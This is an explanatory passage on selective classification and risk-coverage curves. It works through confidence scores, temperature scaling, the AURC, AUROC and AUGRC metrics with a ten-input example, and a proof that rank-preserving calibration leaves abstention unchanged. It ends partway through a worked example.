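# Selective prediction and risk-coverage curves: why rank-preserving calibration cannot change which inputs a classifier abstains on

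## Classifiers that may decline to answer

Selective prediction means letting a machine-learning system answer some inputs and decline the rest. The system is usually a classifier, a function that assigns each input one label from a fixed list, such as 0 to 9 for a scanned digit or "cat" and "dog" for a photograph. An ordinary classifier must label every input, however unclear. A selective classifier may abstain, leaving the input to a person or some other process. Older work calls this classification with a reject option.

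The operator of a classifier that can abstain accepts fewer automatic answers in return for fewer mistakes among them. Whether this is worthwhile depends on which inputs the classifier declines. If the declined inputs are no more error-prone than the others, abstention reduces the number of answers without lowering the error rate. Most systems assign each prediction a confidence score, answer when the score reaches a threshold, and abstain otherwise.

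### From logits to a confidence score

A neural network that sorts inputs into $K$ classes ends in a layer that outputs $K$ raw numbers, one per class. These are the logits. They can be negative, and they have no natural scale. The softmax function turns them into positive numbers that sum to one, by exponentiating each logit $z_k$ and dividing by the total:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

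Suppose a network has the classes cat, dog and fox, and for one photograph it outputs the logits 2, 1 and 0. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1.00, which add up to 11.11, so the softmax probabilities are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. The network predicts "cat", the class with the largest probability. That probability, 0.665, is the maximum softmax probability (MSP), a simple and very common confidence score.

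This arithmetic does not guarantee that the network is right about 66.5% of the photographs that get a score of 0.665. Softmax outputs have the form of probabilities, but only a comparison with real outcomes can show whether they match how often the network is right.

### Answering and abstaining

A selective classifier is a pair: a predictor $f$, and a confidence score $s$ that the system compares with a threshold $\tau$. For an input $x$ the system outputs $f(x)$ if $s(x) \ge \tau$, and abstains if $s(x) < \tau$. Two quantities describe how it performs. Coverage is the share of inputs that the system answers, and selective risk is the error rate among the answered inputs only:

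$$\text{coverage} = \Pr\big(s(X) \ge \tau\big), \qquad \text{selective risk} = \Pr\big(f(X) \ne Y \mid s(X) \ge \tau\big)$$

Here $X$ is a random input and $Y$ its true label. We can compute coverage and selective risk on a test set by counting. If the predictor classifies 900 of 1,000 images correctly, its error rate without abstention is 10%. If the threshold accepts 700 of those images and 21 of the accepted predictions are wrong, coverage is 70% and selective risk is 21/700, or 3%. The system avoids the remaining 79 errors, but it also declines 221 images that it would have classified correctly.

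A system that declines nearly everything can have a tiny selective risk, so selective risk is hard to interpret without coverage. Plotting selective risk against coverage as the threshold falls gives the risk-coverage curve, which researchers often summarize with a single number. To compare two scores fairly at one point on the curve, they compare them at matched coverage, setting each threshold so that both systems answer the same share of inputs.

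*Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) describes two ways to choose an operating point on the risk-coverage curve. The bounded-improvement model maximizes coverage subject to a limit on selective risk, while the bounded-abstention model minimizes selective risk subject to a minimum coverage.

### The reject option from 1957 to 2017

The idea came from work on machines that read text. Chow (1957) treated character recognition as statistical inference. He assumed that the designer knows the character style and the statistics of the noise, assigned weights to errors, rejections and correct recognitions, and looked for the best system under those weights. The resulting rule rejects a character when even its most probable reading is not probable enough to justify the risk of an error. In 1970 he added a general relation between the error rate and the rejection rate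 of the optimal system. Both results require the true probabilities, which the builder of a real system rarely has.

Engineers rejected characters using whatever scores their machines produced. Geist and Wilkinson (1992), in *OCR Error Rate Versus Rejection Rate for Isolated Handprint Characters*, analysed the results of a conference at which more than 25 organisations had tested their readers on 58,646 handprinted digits. Some entrants submitted a list of the images to reject, which gave one point on a plot of error rate against rejection rate. Most submitted a confidence between 0 and 1 for every image, which gave the whole curve, because the order of the confidences determined the order of rejection. Squaring every confidence in a file would have left the curve unchanged, since squaring numbers between 0 and 1 preserves their order.

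In the same test, one system seemed to reject errors far more efficiently than its rivals. But its developers had deliberately given an illegal label to 90% of the characters behind that result, which guaranteed errors that were easy to reject. Such a curve can therefore look better because the predictor is worse, so a clean test of a confidence score holds the predictor fixed.

El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, introduced the term "selective classification" and studied the trade-off between risk and coverage. Their definitions slightly generalize those above by allowing other measures of loss and letting a system accept an input with some probability between 0 and 1. They asked what a learner can guarantee from $m$ labelled examples, without Chow's assumption that the distributions are known. Their answer covers the noise-free case,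 in which at least one of the rules available to the learner labels every input correctly. The learner can then avoid errors by keeping every rule that fits the training data and abstaining wherever two of those rules disagree. If the number of candidate rules is finite, the guaranteed limit on the share of declined inputs shrinks in proportion to $1/m$. With linear classifiers, of which there are infinitely many, an unfavourable distribution can force any learner that must make no errors to decline every input.

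This error-free strategy does not threshold a confidence score, as El-Yaniv and Wiener remarked. Thresholding was and still is a heuristic that people use because a trained network already outputs a score.

Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, applied that heuristic to deep networks and added a guarantee. They kept the trained network unchanged, used MSP as the score (calling it "softmax response"), and chose the threshold on a labelled sample so that the true selective risk stays below a chosen target with high probability. They preferred a risk target to Chow's costs because costs are often hard to specify. For example, it is unclear how many needless handovers to a human driver are as bad as one wrong decision by an autopilot. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) pointed out that, except in special cases, nobody had formally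 shown the best strategy for a risk target, even with the true probabilities known.

Geifman and El-Yaniv applied the method to a network with an error rate of about 6.5% on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The network then answered 78.6% of the test images with a guaranteed error rate below 1%. On ImageNet, a much larger collection with 1,000 classes, they guaranteed 2% error at almost 60% coverage, counting a prediction as right if the true label was among the network's top five. Each guarantee holds with probability 99.9%.

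Their experiments also compared MSP with Monte Carlo dropout, which runs the network repeatedly with randomly chosen units switched off and treats large variation in the output as a sign of uncertainty. At 60% coverage on ImageNet, the error rate, now counting only the top prediction, was 10% with MSP and more than 20% with the dropout score. The network and the coverage were the same in both cases, so the whole difference came from which images each score accepted.

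### Calibration and temperature scaling

In the same year, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, looked at softmax outputs with a different requirement in mind. They wanted the numbers to be believable as probabilities. A classifier is calibrated when its stated confidence agrees with its observed accuracy: of 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.8, about 80 should be right. Perfect calibration requires this at every level of confidence $p$:

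$$\Pr\big(f(X) = Y \mid s(X) = p\big) = p$$

A test set rarely contains many inputs with exactly the same score, so researchers group predictions into bins of similar confidence and compare averages. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy over the bins, weighted by the number of predictions in each:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\,\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\,\big|$$

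Here $n$ is the number of predictions, $B_m$ is the set of predictions in bin $m$, and acc and conf are the accuracy and average confidence in that bin. A bin with a fifth of all predictions, an average confidence of 0.9 and an accuracy of 0.7 adds 0.04 to the total. Guo and colleagues used 15 bins of equal width.

They found that the networks of their day did badly on this measure. On CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, a 110-layer network had an ECE of 16.53%, with confidence far above accuracy, while an older five-layer network had 4.85%. Their tentative explanation is plausible. Once a network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, training can still reduce the loss by raising the network's confidence in those predictions. In one training run, the error rate on test images fell from 29% to 27% while overfitting made the probabilities worse.

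They recommended temperature scaling, which divides all the logits by one positive number $T$, the temperature, before the softmax. The new confidence score is the largest of the resulting probabilities. A temperature above 1 flattens the probabilities, and one below 1 sharpens them. With $T = 2$, the logits in the cat example become 1, 0.5 and 0, and the probabilities become 0.506, 0.307 and 0.186, so the confidence in "cat" drops from 0.665 to 0.506.

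To find $T$, the developer freezes the network and takes a validation set of labelled examples that the network did not train on. The developer then picks the $T$ that minimises the negative log-likelihood, which is the sum over those examples of minus the logarithm of the probability given to the true class. This loss is very high for confident mistakes, so an overconfident network gets a $T$ above 1. The search takes a fraction of a second because $T$ is a single number. Scaling by this $T$ reduced the 110-layer network's ECE from 16.53% to 1.26%.

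Temperature scaling never changes the predicted class. Dividing all of an input's logits by the same positive number keeps them in the same order. Softmax then exponentiates them and divides by their sum, which also preserves the order. If "cat" had the largest probability before scaling, it still does at any temperature, so accuracy stays the same. More flexible methods such as matrix scaling, which passes the logits through a fitted linear transformation, can change predictions. On the same CIFAR-100 network, matrix scaling overfitted the validation data so badly that the ECE rose to 25.49%.

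Temperature scaling preserves the order of the classes within a single input, but this does not guarantee that it preserves the order of different inputs by confidence.

### Calibration and ranking

A classifier's "confidence" score has two distinct uses. It can estimate how often the classifier is right, so that answers given with 80% confidence are correct 80% of the time, and it can rank right answers above wrong ones. A score can work well for either use and fail completely for the other.

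A classifier that gets 80 of 100 inputs right and gives every prediction a confidence of 0.8 is perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of zero. But its confidence scores can't guide abstention, because any threshold accepts either every input or none. If the operator picks 80 of the tied inputs at random, the expected error rate among them is still 20%. Suppose a second score instead gives 0.99 to each of the 80 right predictions and 0.98 to each of the 20 wrong ones. All 100 fall in the top bin, where the average confidence is 0.988 and the accuracy is 0.80, so the ECE is 18.8%, worse than that of the uncalibrated 110-layer network. Yet at 80% coverage the classifier answers only the 80 inputs it gets right, so its selective risk is zero.

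Calibration requires only that each score equal the average accuracy over all inputs that share it, and those inputs can be a mix of easy and hard ones. Each input also has its own correctness probability, the true probability that the prediction is right given that input. Matching this probability on every input is a much stronger condition than calibration. A score that did so would be calibrated and would also rank inputs as well as any score computed from the inputs can.

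Something similar happens in language models. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues, 2026) describes models trained to decide, before attempting a question, whether to solve it or pass it to a stronger system. One version of the small model Qwen3-4B, fine-tuned on explanations written by a stronger model, chose to solve 82.4% of the mathematics questions it was given. It could solve 81.8% of them, meaning that at least one of five attempts was correct. Although these rates are nearly equal, only 79.0% of its individual decisions were correct, fewer than if it had attempted every question. A version trained by reinforcement learning made the correct decision 87.8% of the time. The result shows that a correct overall rate reveals little about individual decisions, but it is more an analogy than a test, because the decisions are yes-or-no and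 agreement on one overall rate is a far weaker condition than calibration at every level of confidence.

When the predictor and the share of answered inputs are fixed, two scores can differ only in which inputs they accept, and that depends on how they rank the inputs. Geifman and El-Yaniv relied on this when they defended MSP against the complaint that softmax outputs are not real probabilities, since they needed a score only to rank inputs coherently. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, describe order-preserving calibration as "often believed to strengthen selective classifiers", but argue that it does little for them because it rarely alters the ranking. The numerical values do matter when an operator fixes the threshold, say at 0.8, and lets the coverage vary.

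## Drawing and scoring a risk-coverage curve

Ten test inputs are enough to draw a risk-coverage curve by hand. Suppose a two-class classifier uses MSP as its confidence score. The larger of the two class probabilities is at least 0.5, so every score lies between 0.5 and 1. Sorted from high to low, the ten scores are 0.99, 0.97, 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.70, 0.65, 0.60 and 0.55. The third, seventh and ninth predictions are wrong, so the error rate without abstention is 30%.

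With the threshold at 0.99, the system answers only the first input. Lowering the threshold to 0.97 adds the second, and so on down to 0.55, where the system answers all ten inputs. At each step, selective risk is the fraction of answers so far that are wrong. The last column gives the risk for the best possible ordering of the same ten predictions, which is derived in the next subsection.

| Coverage | Threshold | Prediction added | Errors so far | Selective risk | Risk under the oracle ordering |
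|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.99 | right | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 20% | 0.97 | right | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 30% | 0.95 | wrong | 1 | 0.333 | 0 |
| 40% | 0.90 | right | 1 | 0.250 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.85 | right | 1 | 0.200 | 0 |
| 60% | 0.80 | right | 1 | 0.167 | 0 |
| 70% | 0.70 | wrong | 2 | 0.286 | 0 |
| 80% | 0.65 | right | 2 | 0.250 | 0.125 |
| 90% | 0.60 | wrong | 3 | 0.333 | 0.222 |
| 100% | 0.55 | right | 3 | 0.300 | 0.300 |

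As with the handprinted digits, squaring every score would change only the threshold column.

The curve is jagged because each error raises the risk and each correct answer lowers it. Answering fewer inputs therefore doesn't always lower the risk. At 30% coverage the risk is 33%, slightly higher than with no abstention. On a larger test set the jumps are smaller. Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv (2018) plotted the curve of a CIFAR-100 network on 10,000 images in *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers*. The network's selective risk climbs steadily with coverage, from about 6% when it answers half the images to about 29% when it answers all of them.

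### The oracle ordering

Reordering the inputs can't turn a wrong prediction into a right one, so the curve has a lower bound. The best possible order, called the oracle ordering, places all the right predictions before all the wrong ones.

Its accuracy curve follows from counting. Let $a$ be the classifier's overall accuracy and $c$ the coverage. As long as $c \le a$, there are enough right predictions to fill the accepted set, so every answer is right. Beyond that point the system has already accepted all the right predictions, which make up a share $a$ of the inputs, and has to fill the remaining $c - a$ with errors. The accuracy among its answers is then $a/c$:

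$$\text{acc}^*(c) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } c \le a \\ a/c & \text{if } c > a \end{cases}$$

With $a = 0.7$, the accuracy is 1 up to 70% coverage, 0.7/0.8 = 0.875 at 80%, 0.778 at 90%, and 0.7 at 100%. Subtracting these from 1 gives the last column of the table.

Geifman and colleagues describe this ordering as optimal in hindsight, because constructing it requires the labels. A real confidence score depends only on the input, which may not determine whether the prediction is right. Suppose a classifier has exactly a 70% chance of being right on every input. No score could then do better than a random order, but the oracle curve would still lie far below the classifier's. The distance to the oracle curve is therefore an upper limit on what a better score could gain, and the possible gain is sometimes much smaller.

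### AURC and E-AURC

Comparing whole curves is awkward when there are dozens of them, but in 2018 researchers had no agreed single measure of a confidence score. Some used AUROC, and others used measures such as the Brier score that treat the confidence scores as probabilities. Geifman and colleagues proposed the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC), which they computed as the mean of the selective risks at the $n$ possible thresholds:

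$$\text{AURC} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} R_k$$

Here $R_k$ is the error rate among the $k$ highest-scoring inputs. In the example, the ten risks add up to 2.119, so AURC is 0.212 (lower is better). The oracle ordering has risks of 0.125, 0.222 and 0.300 at its last three points and zero elsewhere, which gives an area of 0.065. The excess area, E-AURC, is the difference between the two areas, 0.147.

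*Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* interprets AURC as an estimate of the expected selective risk when the target coverage is picked uniformly at random. A score that orders the inputs at random has an expected risk of 30% at every coverage, so its expected AURC is 0.300. The example score's AURC of 0.212 is better than that but much worse than the oracle's 0.065. Rabanser and Papernot describe E-AURC as the gap between the oracle's accuracy and the achieved accuracy, added up over all coverages.

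All the areas in this section are plain means over the ten points, and other conventions give different values. Geifman and colleagues also approximate the oracle's area by an integral, which gives $r + (1-r)\ln(1-r)$ for an overall error rate $r$. With $r = 0.3$ this is 0.050, below the exact ten-point value of 0.065. On their 10,000 images the two values were nearly identical, at 0.04800 and 0.04802.

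*Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) joins the points with straight lines and divides the area under them by the width of the coverage range from $1/n$ to 1. For the ten predictions, this gives 0.219, or 0.197 without the division. When several inputs have the same score, the risk partway through the group depends on which input comes first. *ShiftGuard* (2026), a study of image classifiers, uses the expected risk under a random order within the group. If the third and fourth scores in the example were both 0.95, the expected number of errors at 30% coverage would drop from 1 to 0.5, and AURC would fall from 0.212 to 0.195.

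### AUROC

AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct prediction scores above a randomly chosen wrong one, so it is computed by comparing pairs, without using coverage. The example has seven correct predictions and three wrong ones, which make 21 pairs. Two correct predictions score above the error in third place, five above the error in seventh place, and six above the error in ninth place. So 13 of the 21 pairs are correctly ordered, and the AUROC is 0.62. A random ordering scores 0.5 on average, and the oracle ordering scores 1.

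The pairs don't show how accurate the classifier is, so a classifier with 99% accuracy and one with 40% accuracy can have the same AUROC. This independence from accuracy is both the main reason for using AUROC and the main complaint about it.

Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023), in *What Can We Learn from the Selective Prediction and Uncertainty Estimation Performance*, compare 523 ImageNet classifiers of very different accuracies. They illustrate the difficulty with two imaginary models that predict whether a stock will rise, fall or stay level. Model A is right 95% of the time and gives every prediction a confidence of 0.95. Model B is right 40% of the time, but its confidence is 0.6 whenever it is right and 0.4 whenever it is wrong. An investor using B can avoid every mistake by skipping the stocks with a confidence of 0.4, whereas an investor using A runs a 5% risk on each trade and has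 no way to reduce it.

AURC puts A well ahead. On a large test set, A's area is 0.05 because its risk is 5% at every coverage, while B's is about 0.23 because it makes so many errors once coverage passes 40%. AUROC reverses the order, with 0.5 for A and 1 for B. I don't think either order is wrong in general. Someone who has to act on every stock would be foolish to choose B, which is wrong 60% of the time at full coverage. The example shows that AURC combines the classifier's accuracy with the quality of its ranking, and that a large enough difference in accuracy can completely hide a difference in ranking quality.

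Geifman and colleagues introduced E-AURC to make comparisons across problems meaningful. Subtracting the oracle's area helps, since model B gets an E-AURC of zero, but Galil and colleagues found that E-AURC still depends on accuracy. For example, a score with no information has an AURC equal to the error rate $r$, so its E-AURC is approximately $-(1-r)\ln(1-r)$. This is 0.049 for a classifier with a 5% error rate and 0.250 for one with a 30% error rate, so the first score looks five times better even though both are useless.

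Cattelan and Silva (2023), in *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator*, proposed dividing by that quantity:

$$\text{NAURC} = \frac{\text{AURC} - \text{AURC}_{\text{oracle}}}{r - \text{AURC}_{\text{oracle}}}$$

This normalized AURC is 0 for the oracle ordering and 1 for a random one, whatever the accuracy. For the ten predictions it is 0.147/0.235, or 0.63. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026), which studies how to identify molecules from mass spectra, reports the same ratio under the name relative AURC.

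### Confident errors and the generalized risk

Normalization leaves another property of AURC untouched. An error in position $t$ raises the selective risk at $t$ and at every later point, by $1/k$ when the system answers $k$ inputs. Its total contribution to AURC is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=t}^{n}\frac{1}{k}$$

In the example, the error in third place contributes 0.143 to the AURC, the one in seventh place 0.048 and the one in ninth place 0.021. The most confident error therefore accounts for about two thirds of the total.

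*A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues, 2024) derives the weight that each error has in AURC as the test set grows without limit. If $G$ is the share of inputs that score no higher than a given input, an error on that input has the weight $-\ln(1-G)$. The weight is 0.69 for an input in the middle of the ranking and 4.6 for one at the edge of the top 1%. The weights average one, so AURC is a weighted error rate in which only errors among the most confident 37% of inputs count more than average. The weight has no upper limit. In a finite test set, an error on the most confident prediction has a weight of 2.9 if there are ten inputs and 9.8 if there are 10,000.

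Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, consider it a flaw to average selective risk over thresholds. Each selective risk describes only the inputs accepted at one threshold. At the left end of the curve there may be only a few of these, so a single error produces a very high risk. To judge a system overall, they want the probability that any input entering it ends up as an undetected error. They accept selective risk for a system with a fixed threshold, where a doctor may want to tell a patient how often accepted predictions are wrong.

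Their remedy is to count the accepted errors as before but divide by all $n$ inputs:

$$\text{generalized risk}(\tau) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}[f(x_i) \ne y_i]\;\mathbb{1}[s(x_i) \ge \tau]$$

Generalized risk equals selective risk times coverage. In the example, it takes the values 0, 0, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.3 as coverage grows. The curve never falls, so the spike at 30% coverage disappears. The area under it, AUGRC, is the mean of these values, 0.14.

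An error in position $t$ now contributes $(n-t+1)/n^2$, which falls in equal steps down the ranking. The three errors contribute 0.08, 0.04 and 0.02. The early error still counts most, as it should, because the system accepts it at eight of the ten thresholds. Its share of the total falls from 67% to 57%. The difference is modest for ten inputs but grows with the size of the test set. With 10,000 inputs, an error on the most confident prediction has almost ten times the average weight in AURC but only twice the average in AUGRC.

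AUGRC also has an exact link to accuracy and AUROC, which Traub and colleagues derive:

$$\text{AUGRC} = (1 - \text{AUROC})\,a(1-a) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-a)^2$$

The first term is the area added by imperfect ranking, and the second is the oracle's area, which no reordering can reduce. With $a = 0.7$ and an AUROC of 13/21, the terms are 0.08 and 0.045, which sum to 0.125. The ten-point mean is 0.14 because the formula treats coverage as continuous. The difference is half the error rate divided by $n$, which is negligible on any test set of normal size. AUGRC is the probability that, of two inputs drawn at random, the first is misclassified and scores above the second.

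### Two scores for the same classifier

The metrics can disagree even when accuracy is the same. A second confidence score for the ten predictions in the example could rank one of the errors first and the other two last. The predictions are unchanged, so the oracle's area is still 0.065.

| | Original score | Second score |
|---|---|---|
| AURC (lower is better) | 0.212 | 0.324 |
| E-AURC (lower is better) | 0.147 | 0.259 |
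| AUROC (higher is better) | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| AUGRC (lower is better) | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| Selective risk at 20% coverage | 0 | 0.500 |
| Selective risk at 80% coverage | 0.250 | 0.125 |

The second score is better than the original by AUROC and AUGRC, but by AURC it is worse than both the original and a random order, which would have an AURC of 0.300.

For a single classifier, the metrics always fall into these two groups. When accuracy is constant, the formula above makes AUGRC a linear function of AUROC, so the two always agree on which of two confidence scores is better. E-AURC and NAURC agree with AURC because they only subtract and divide by constants. The remaining disagreement is over how much more an error should count when it is near the top of the confidence ranking.

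Cattelan and Silva prefer AURC because a developer who tunes a confidence score to maximize AUROC may end up with the best score for a problem other than selective classification. In the example, this developer would choose the second score, and half the answers at 20% coverage would be wrong.

Traub and colleagues counter with a case from CIFAR-10. They compared DeepGamblers, which trains a network to express reservation about its predictions, with a score based on Monte Carlo dropout. DeepGamblers had the higher accuracy and AUROC, but dropout had the better AURC because DeepGamblers made a few confident errors. Four of its 446 errors fell within the most confident 27% of its predictions and produced the first four spikes in its curve. Both methods made their most confident errors on images that were ambiguous or mislabelled. Because AURC gives such images extra weight, it may partly measure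 labelling mistakes.

This case isn't unusual. When Traub and colleagues ranked 13 confidence scores on six image datasets, replacing AURC with AUGRC changed the top three on five of the six. They repeated the ranking on 500 resampled versions of each test set, and the order under each metric was largely stable, so the differences come mostly from the change of metric.

Their more formal argument persuades me less. They require a metric to improve whenever accuracy or ranking quality improves and the other stays the same, and AURC fails this test. But they measure ranking quality by AUROC, so for a fixed classifier the requirement is that the metric agree with AUROC. AURC does satisfy a weaker requirement: it always improves when a wrong prediction swaps places with a right one just below it. The improvement is $1/(nt)$ if the error was in position $t$, so a swap at the top of the ten improves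 AURC nine times as much as one at the bottom. Every such swap improves AUGRC by $1/n^2$.

The appropriate weighting depends on the coverage at which the system will run. A user who needs a few very reliable answers cares about the top of the ranking, where AURC puts the most weight. For a user who wants to filter out the worst fifth of the predictions, the second score in the table is clearly better, even though its AURC is worse.

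These metrics usually treat every error alike. Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *UtilityBench*, object that a wrong medication dose can do far more harm than a slip in a practice algebra problem. If the third and ninth inputs in the example were those two questions, swapping their positions would leave AURC at 0.212. *UtilityBench* assigns an error penalty to each of 15,000 questions for language models and measures average utility as the share of retained responses grows. Language-model judges set the penalties by comparing questions four at a time, and human annotations served as a check on some of them. The main comparison of 20 models used only a yes-or-no score for whether the model answered, so it provides little evidence about fine-grained ranking. The objection is sound, but it applies more to the usual choice of loss than to AURC, because Geifman and colleagues defined AURC for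 any loss function, including one that penalizes some errors more than others.

### Risk at a fixed coverage, coverage at a fixed risk

A deployed selective classifier runs at one threshold, and none of the areas measures its performance there. A clinic can't work out from an AURC of 0.212 how many cases its staff will have to review, or how often the remaining answers will be wrong. It can read both from the curve, either by choosing a coverage and finding the risk or by choosing a risk and finding the coverage.

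Risk at a fixed coverage is useful when staff can review only a limited number of declined inputs. If they can review two cases in ten, the example classifier must answer the other 80%, and its selective risk is 25%. *ShiftGuard* reports the risk at coverages of 50%, 70%, 80% and 90% alongside AURC, so readers can see where on the curve a difference arises.

A user who has to keep errors below a limit can read the curve in the other direction. In the example, the largest coverage is 60% with a limit of 20%, and 20% with a limit of 10%. A limit of 30% allows full coverage, even though answering 90% of the inputs would break the limit. Galil and colleagues call this measure the selective accuracy constraint and state the limit as a minimum accuracy. In their best ImageNet result, a vision transformer reached 99% accuracy on 47% of the images.

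They also found a pair of classifiers whose summary numbers are badly misleading. EfficientNet-V2-XL, a large convolutional network, had a higher overall accuracy and a better AURC than ViT-B/32-SAM, a smaller vision transformer. But with MSP as the score, the convolutional network could not exceed 95% accuracy at any coverage, whereas the transformer did so at every coverage below 50%. In Cattelan and Silva's plot of the same two curves, the transformer reaches a 2% error rate at 36.2% coverage. The convolutional network's error rate never drops below 5%, and at low coverage it rises as the network abstains on more images, because too many of its most confident predictions are wrong. Because the curves cross, the better classifier depends on the operating point.

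If the user knows only a range of plausible coverages, Galil and colleagues suggest averaging the selective risk over that range. Between 70% and 90% coverage, the original score in the ten-input example has an average risk of 0.290 and the second score has 0.163. The second score is therefore better over this range, although the original score has the better full AURC.

No single number is right for a developer who doesn't yet know the application, and recent papers tend to report several. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) reports E-AURC, but also tunes a threshold for each of a range of target risks and measures how far the risk on the test set is from the target. A good ranking doesn't guarantee a small gap, since the threshold may still be in the wrong place. Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban (2026), in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, evaluated six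 language models on scientific claims and biomedical questions and found only modest differences in accuracy. Abstaining on low-confidence answers cut the error rate substantially at moderate coverage, which a comparison of accuracies alone would not have shown.

### Sampling noise at low coverage

The left end of the curve rests on very little data. At coverage $c$, selective risk is an average over only $cn$ answered inputs, so its standard error is about

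$$\sqrt{\frac{r_c(1-r_c)}{cn}}$$

where $r_c$ is the true selective risk. Suppose a test set has 1,000 inputs and the true risk is 3%. At 70% coverage the standard error is 0.6 percentage points. At 5% coverage, with 50 answers, it is 2.4 points, nearly as large as the risk itself. Rabanser and Papernot include a noise term in their analysis that shrinks with the square root of the size of the evaluation set. Their bound uses the same term at every coverage, so it doesn't show this growth toward the left.

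An observed risk of zero can be especially misleading. If all 50 answers are right, the true error rate could still be as high as about 6% at the usual 95% confidence level. In the ten-input example, the top two answers are both right, but the true error rate at the threshold that accepts only those two could be as high as 78%.

AURC has the same problem because it gives the noisiest part of the curve the most weight. Zhou and colleagues show that the usual estimate from a finite test set is biased in general, though it converges to the true value as the set grows. A common precaution is to bootstrap, which means recomputing the metric on many random resamples of the data and reporting the spread. *Operadic consistency* (2026) used 2,000 resamples to test whether adding a consistency signal improves language models' confidence scores, and gave intervals for both AUROC and the area under the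 accuracy-coverage curve. In some settings on the question sets StrategyQA and DROP, the intervals for both metrics included zero, so the apparent gains there may be due to chance.

Pooling several small test sets doesn't always solve this. The Pap smear study split its data into five parts and fitted a separate temperature for each. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* warns that pooling the predictions mixes scores on different scales, so the pooled AURC can differ appreciably from the average over the five parts.

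Noise also makes it unreliable to choose a threshold from the lowest point on a curve. With a risk limit of 17%, the ten predictions seem to permit 60% coverage, but only because three right answers happen to come just before the next error. The risk at that threshold will probably be higher on new inputs. *When should we trust the annotation?* therefore sets the threshold with Geifman and El-Yaniv's 2017 procedure, which leaves a margin for sampling error. The paper then checks the resulting risk and coverage on held-out data.

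## Why rescaling scores in the same order leaves the accepted inputs unchanged

A risk-coverage curve depends on the order in which a system accepts its inputs. Many calibration methods change the scores but keep this order, and such methods can't move the curve. Suppose a developer replaces every confidence score $s(x)$ with $\varphi(s(x))$, where $\varphi$ is a fixed function. The system answers exactly the same inputs as before, with the same answers, under these conditions:

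- $\varphi$ is strictly increasing over the scores that occur, so a higher score stays higher and no two different scores become equal.
- The same $\varphi$ applies to every input.
- The predicted labels stay the same.
- The comparison is at matched coverage, so the operator resets the threshold to answer the same share of inputs.

A function that is strictly increasing in this sense is a rank-preserving map. Squaring preserves rank for scores between 0 and 1, but not for scores that can be negative, because it turns −3 into 9 and 2 into 4. Fitting a separate temperature to each part of a dataset, as the Pap smear study did, and then pooling the parts violates the requirement that the same map apply to every input.

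### The proof

Take any threshold $t$ on the original score. If $s(x) \ge t$, then $\varphi(s(x)) \ge \varphi(t)$, because $\varphi$ is increasing. If $s(x) < t$, then $\varphi(s(x)) < \varphi(t)$, because $\varphi$ is strictly increasing. An input is therefore at or above the old threshold exactly when its new score is at or above the image of that threshold:

$$\{x : s(x) \ge t\} = \{x : \varphi(s(x)) \ge \varphi(t)\}$$

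The step for $s(x) < t$ requires the rescaling function to be strictly increasing. A function that is flat in places could map $s(x)$ and $t$ to the same value, and the system would then accept an input it used to decline.

The operator doesn't need to know $\varphi$ to accept the same inputs. Suppose the operator lowers the threshold on the new score until the system answers 700 of 1,000 inputs. A threshold on either score accepts all inputs at or above some point in the same ranking, so of any two accepted sets, one contains the other. Two accepted sets of 700 inputs must therefore be identical. Inputs with tied original scores remain tied, so the same tie-breaking rule gives the same result.

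Since the system answers the same inputs with the same labels, it makes the same mistakes. Selective risk is therefore the same at every coverage, so AURC, E-AURC, NAURC and AUGRC don't change. AUROC doesn't change either, because each pair of inputs keeps its order. ECE and the negative log-likelihood can change a lot, since they depend on the numerical values of the scores.

Conversely, if two scores put the inputs in the same order, with the same ties, then each is a strictly increasing function of the other. A calibration method that does not change the labels can therefore affect abstention at matched coverage only by changing the order or by creating or breaking ties.

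Rabanser and Papernot use the invariance to argue that monotone calibration does not change the ranking error, which is the accuracy a system loses at a given coverage because its score does not order inputs by correctness probability. Rabanser's thesis, *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025), repeats the argument. Both works also claim that monotone calibration reduces the approximation error, another term in their analysis. That claim appears to be a mistake. They define the approximation error as an average, over the accepted inputs, of a quantity that depends only on the input and its predicted label. Monotone calibration changes neither the accepted inputs nor their labels, so it can't change the average.

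*Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) proves a related result. It gives each prediction a signed margin, positive if the prediction is right and negative if it is wrong, and uses the size of the margin as the confidence. A strictly increasing map $f$ of these margins preserves the accuracy-coverage curve if it is also odd, meaning that $f(-m) = -f(m)$. Adding 1 to every margin is strictly increasing but not odd, and it can change which predictions are most confident. A right prediction with margin 2 moves to 3, and a wrong one with margin −2.5 moves to −1.5. The signed margins keep their order, but the wrong prediction was the more confident of the two and is now the less confident. The invariance therefore requires a map that is increasing in the confidence score itself.

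### Halving the logits of the ten predictions

The ten predictions from the previous section came from a two-class classifier. With two classes, MSP depends only on the difference $\Delta$ between the larger logit and the smaller one:

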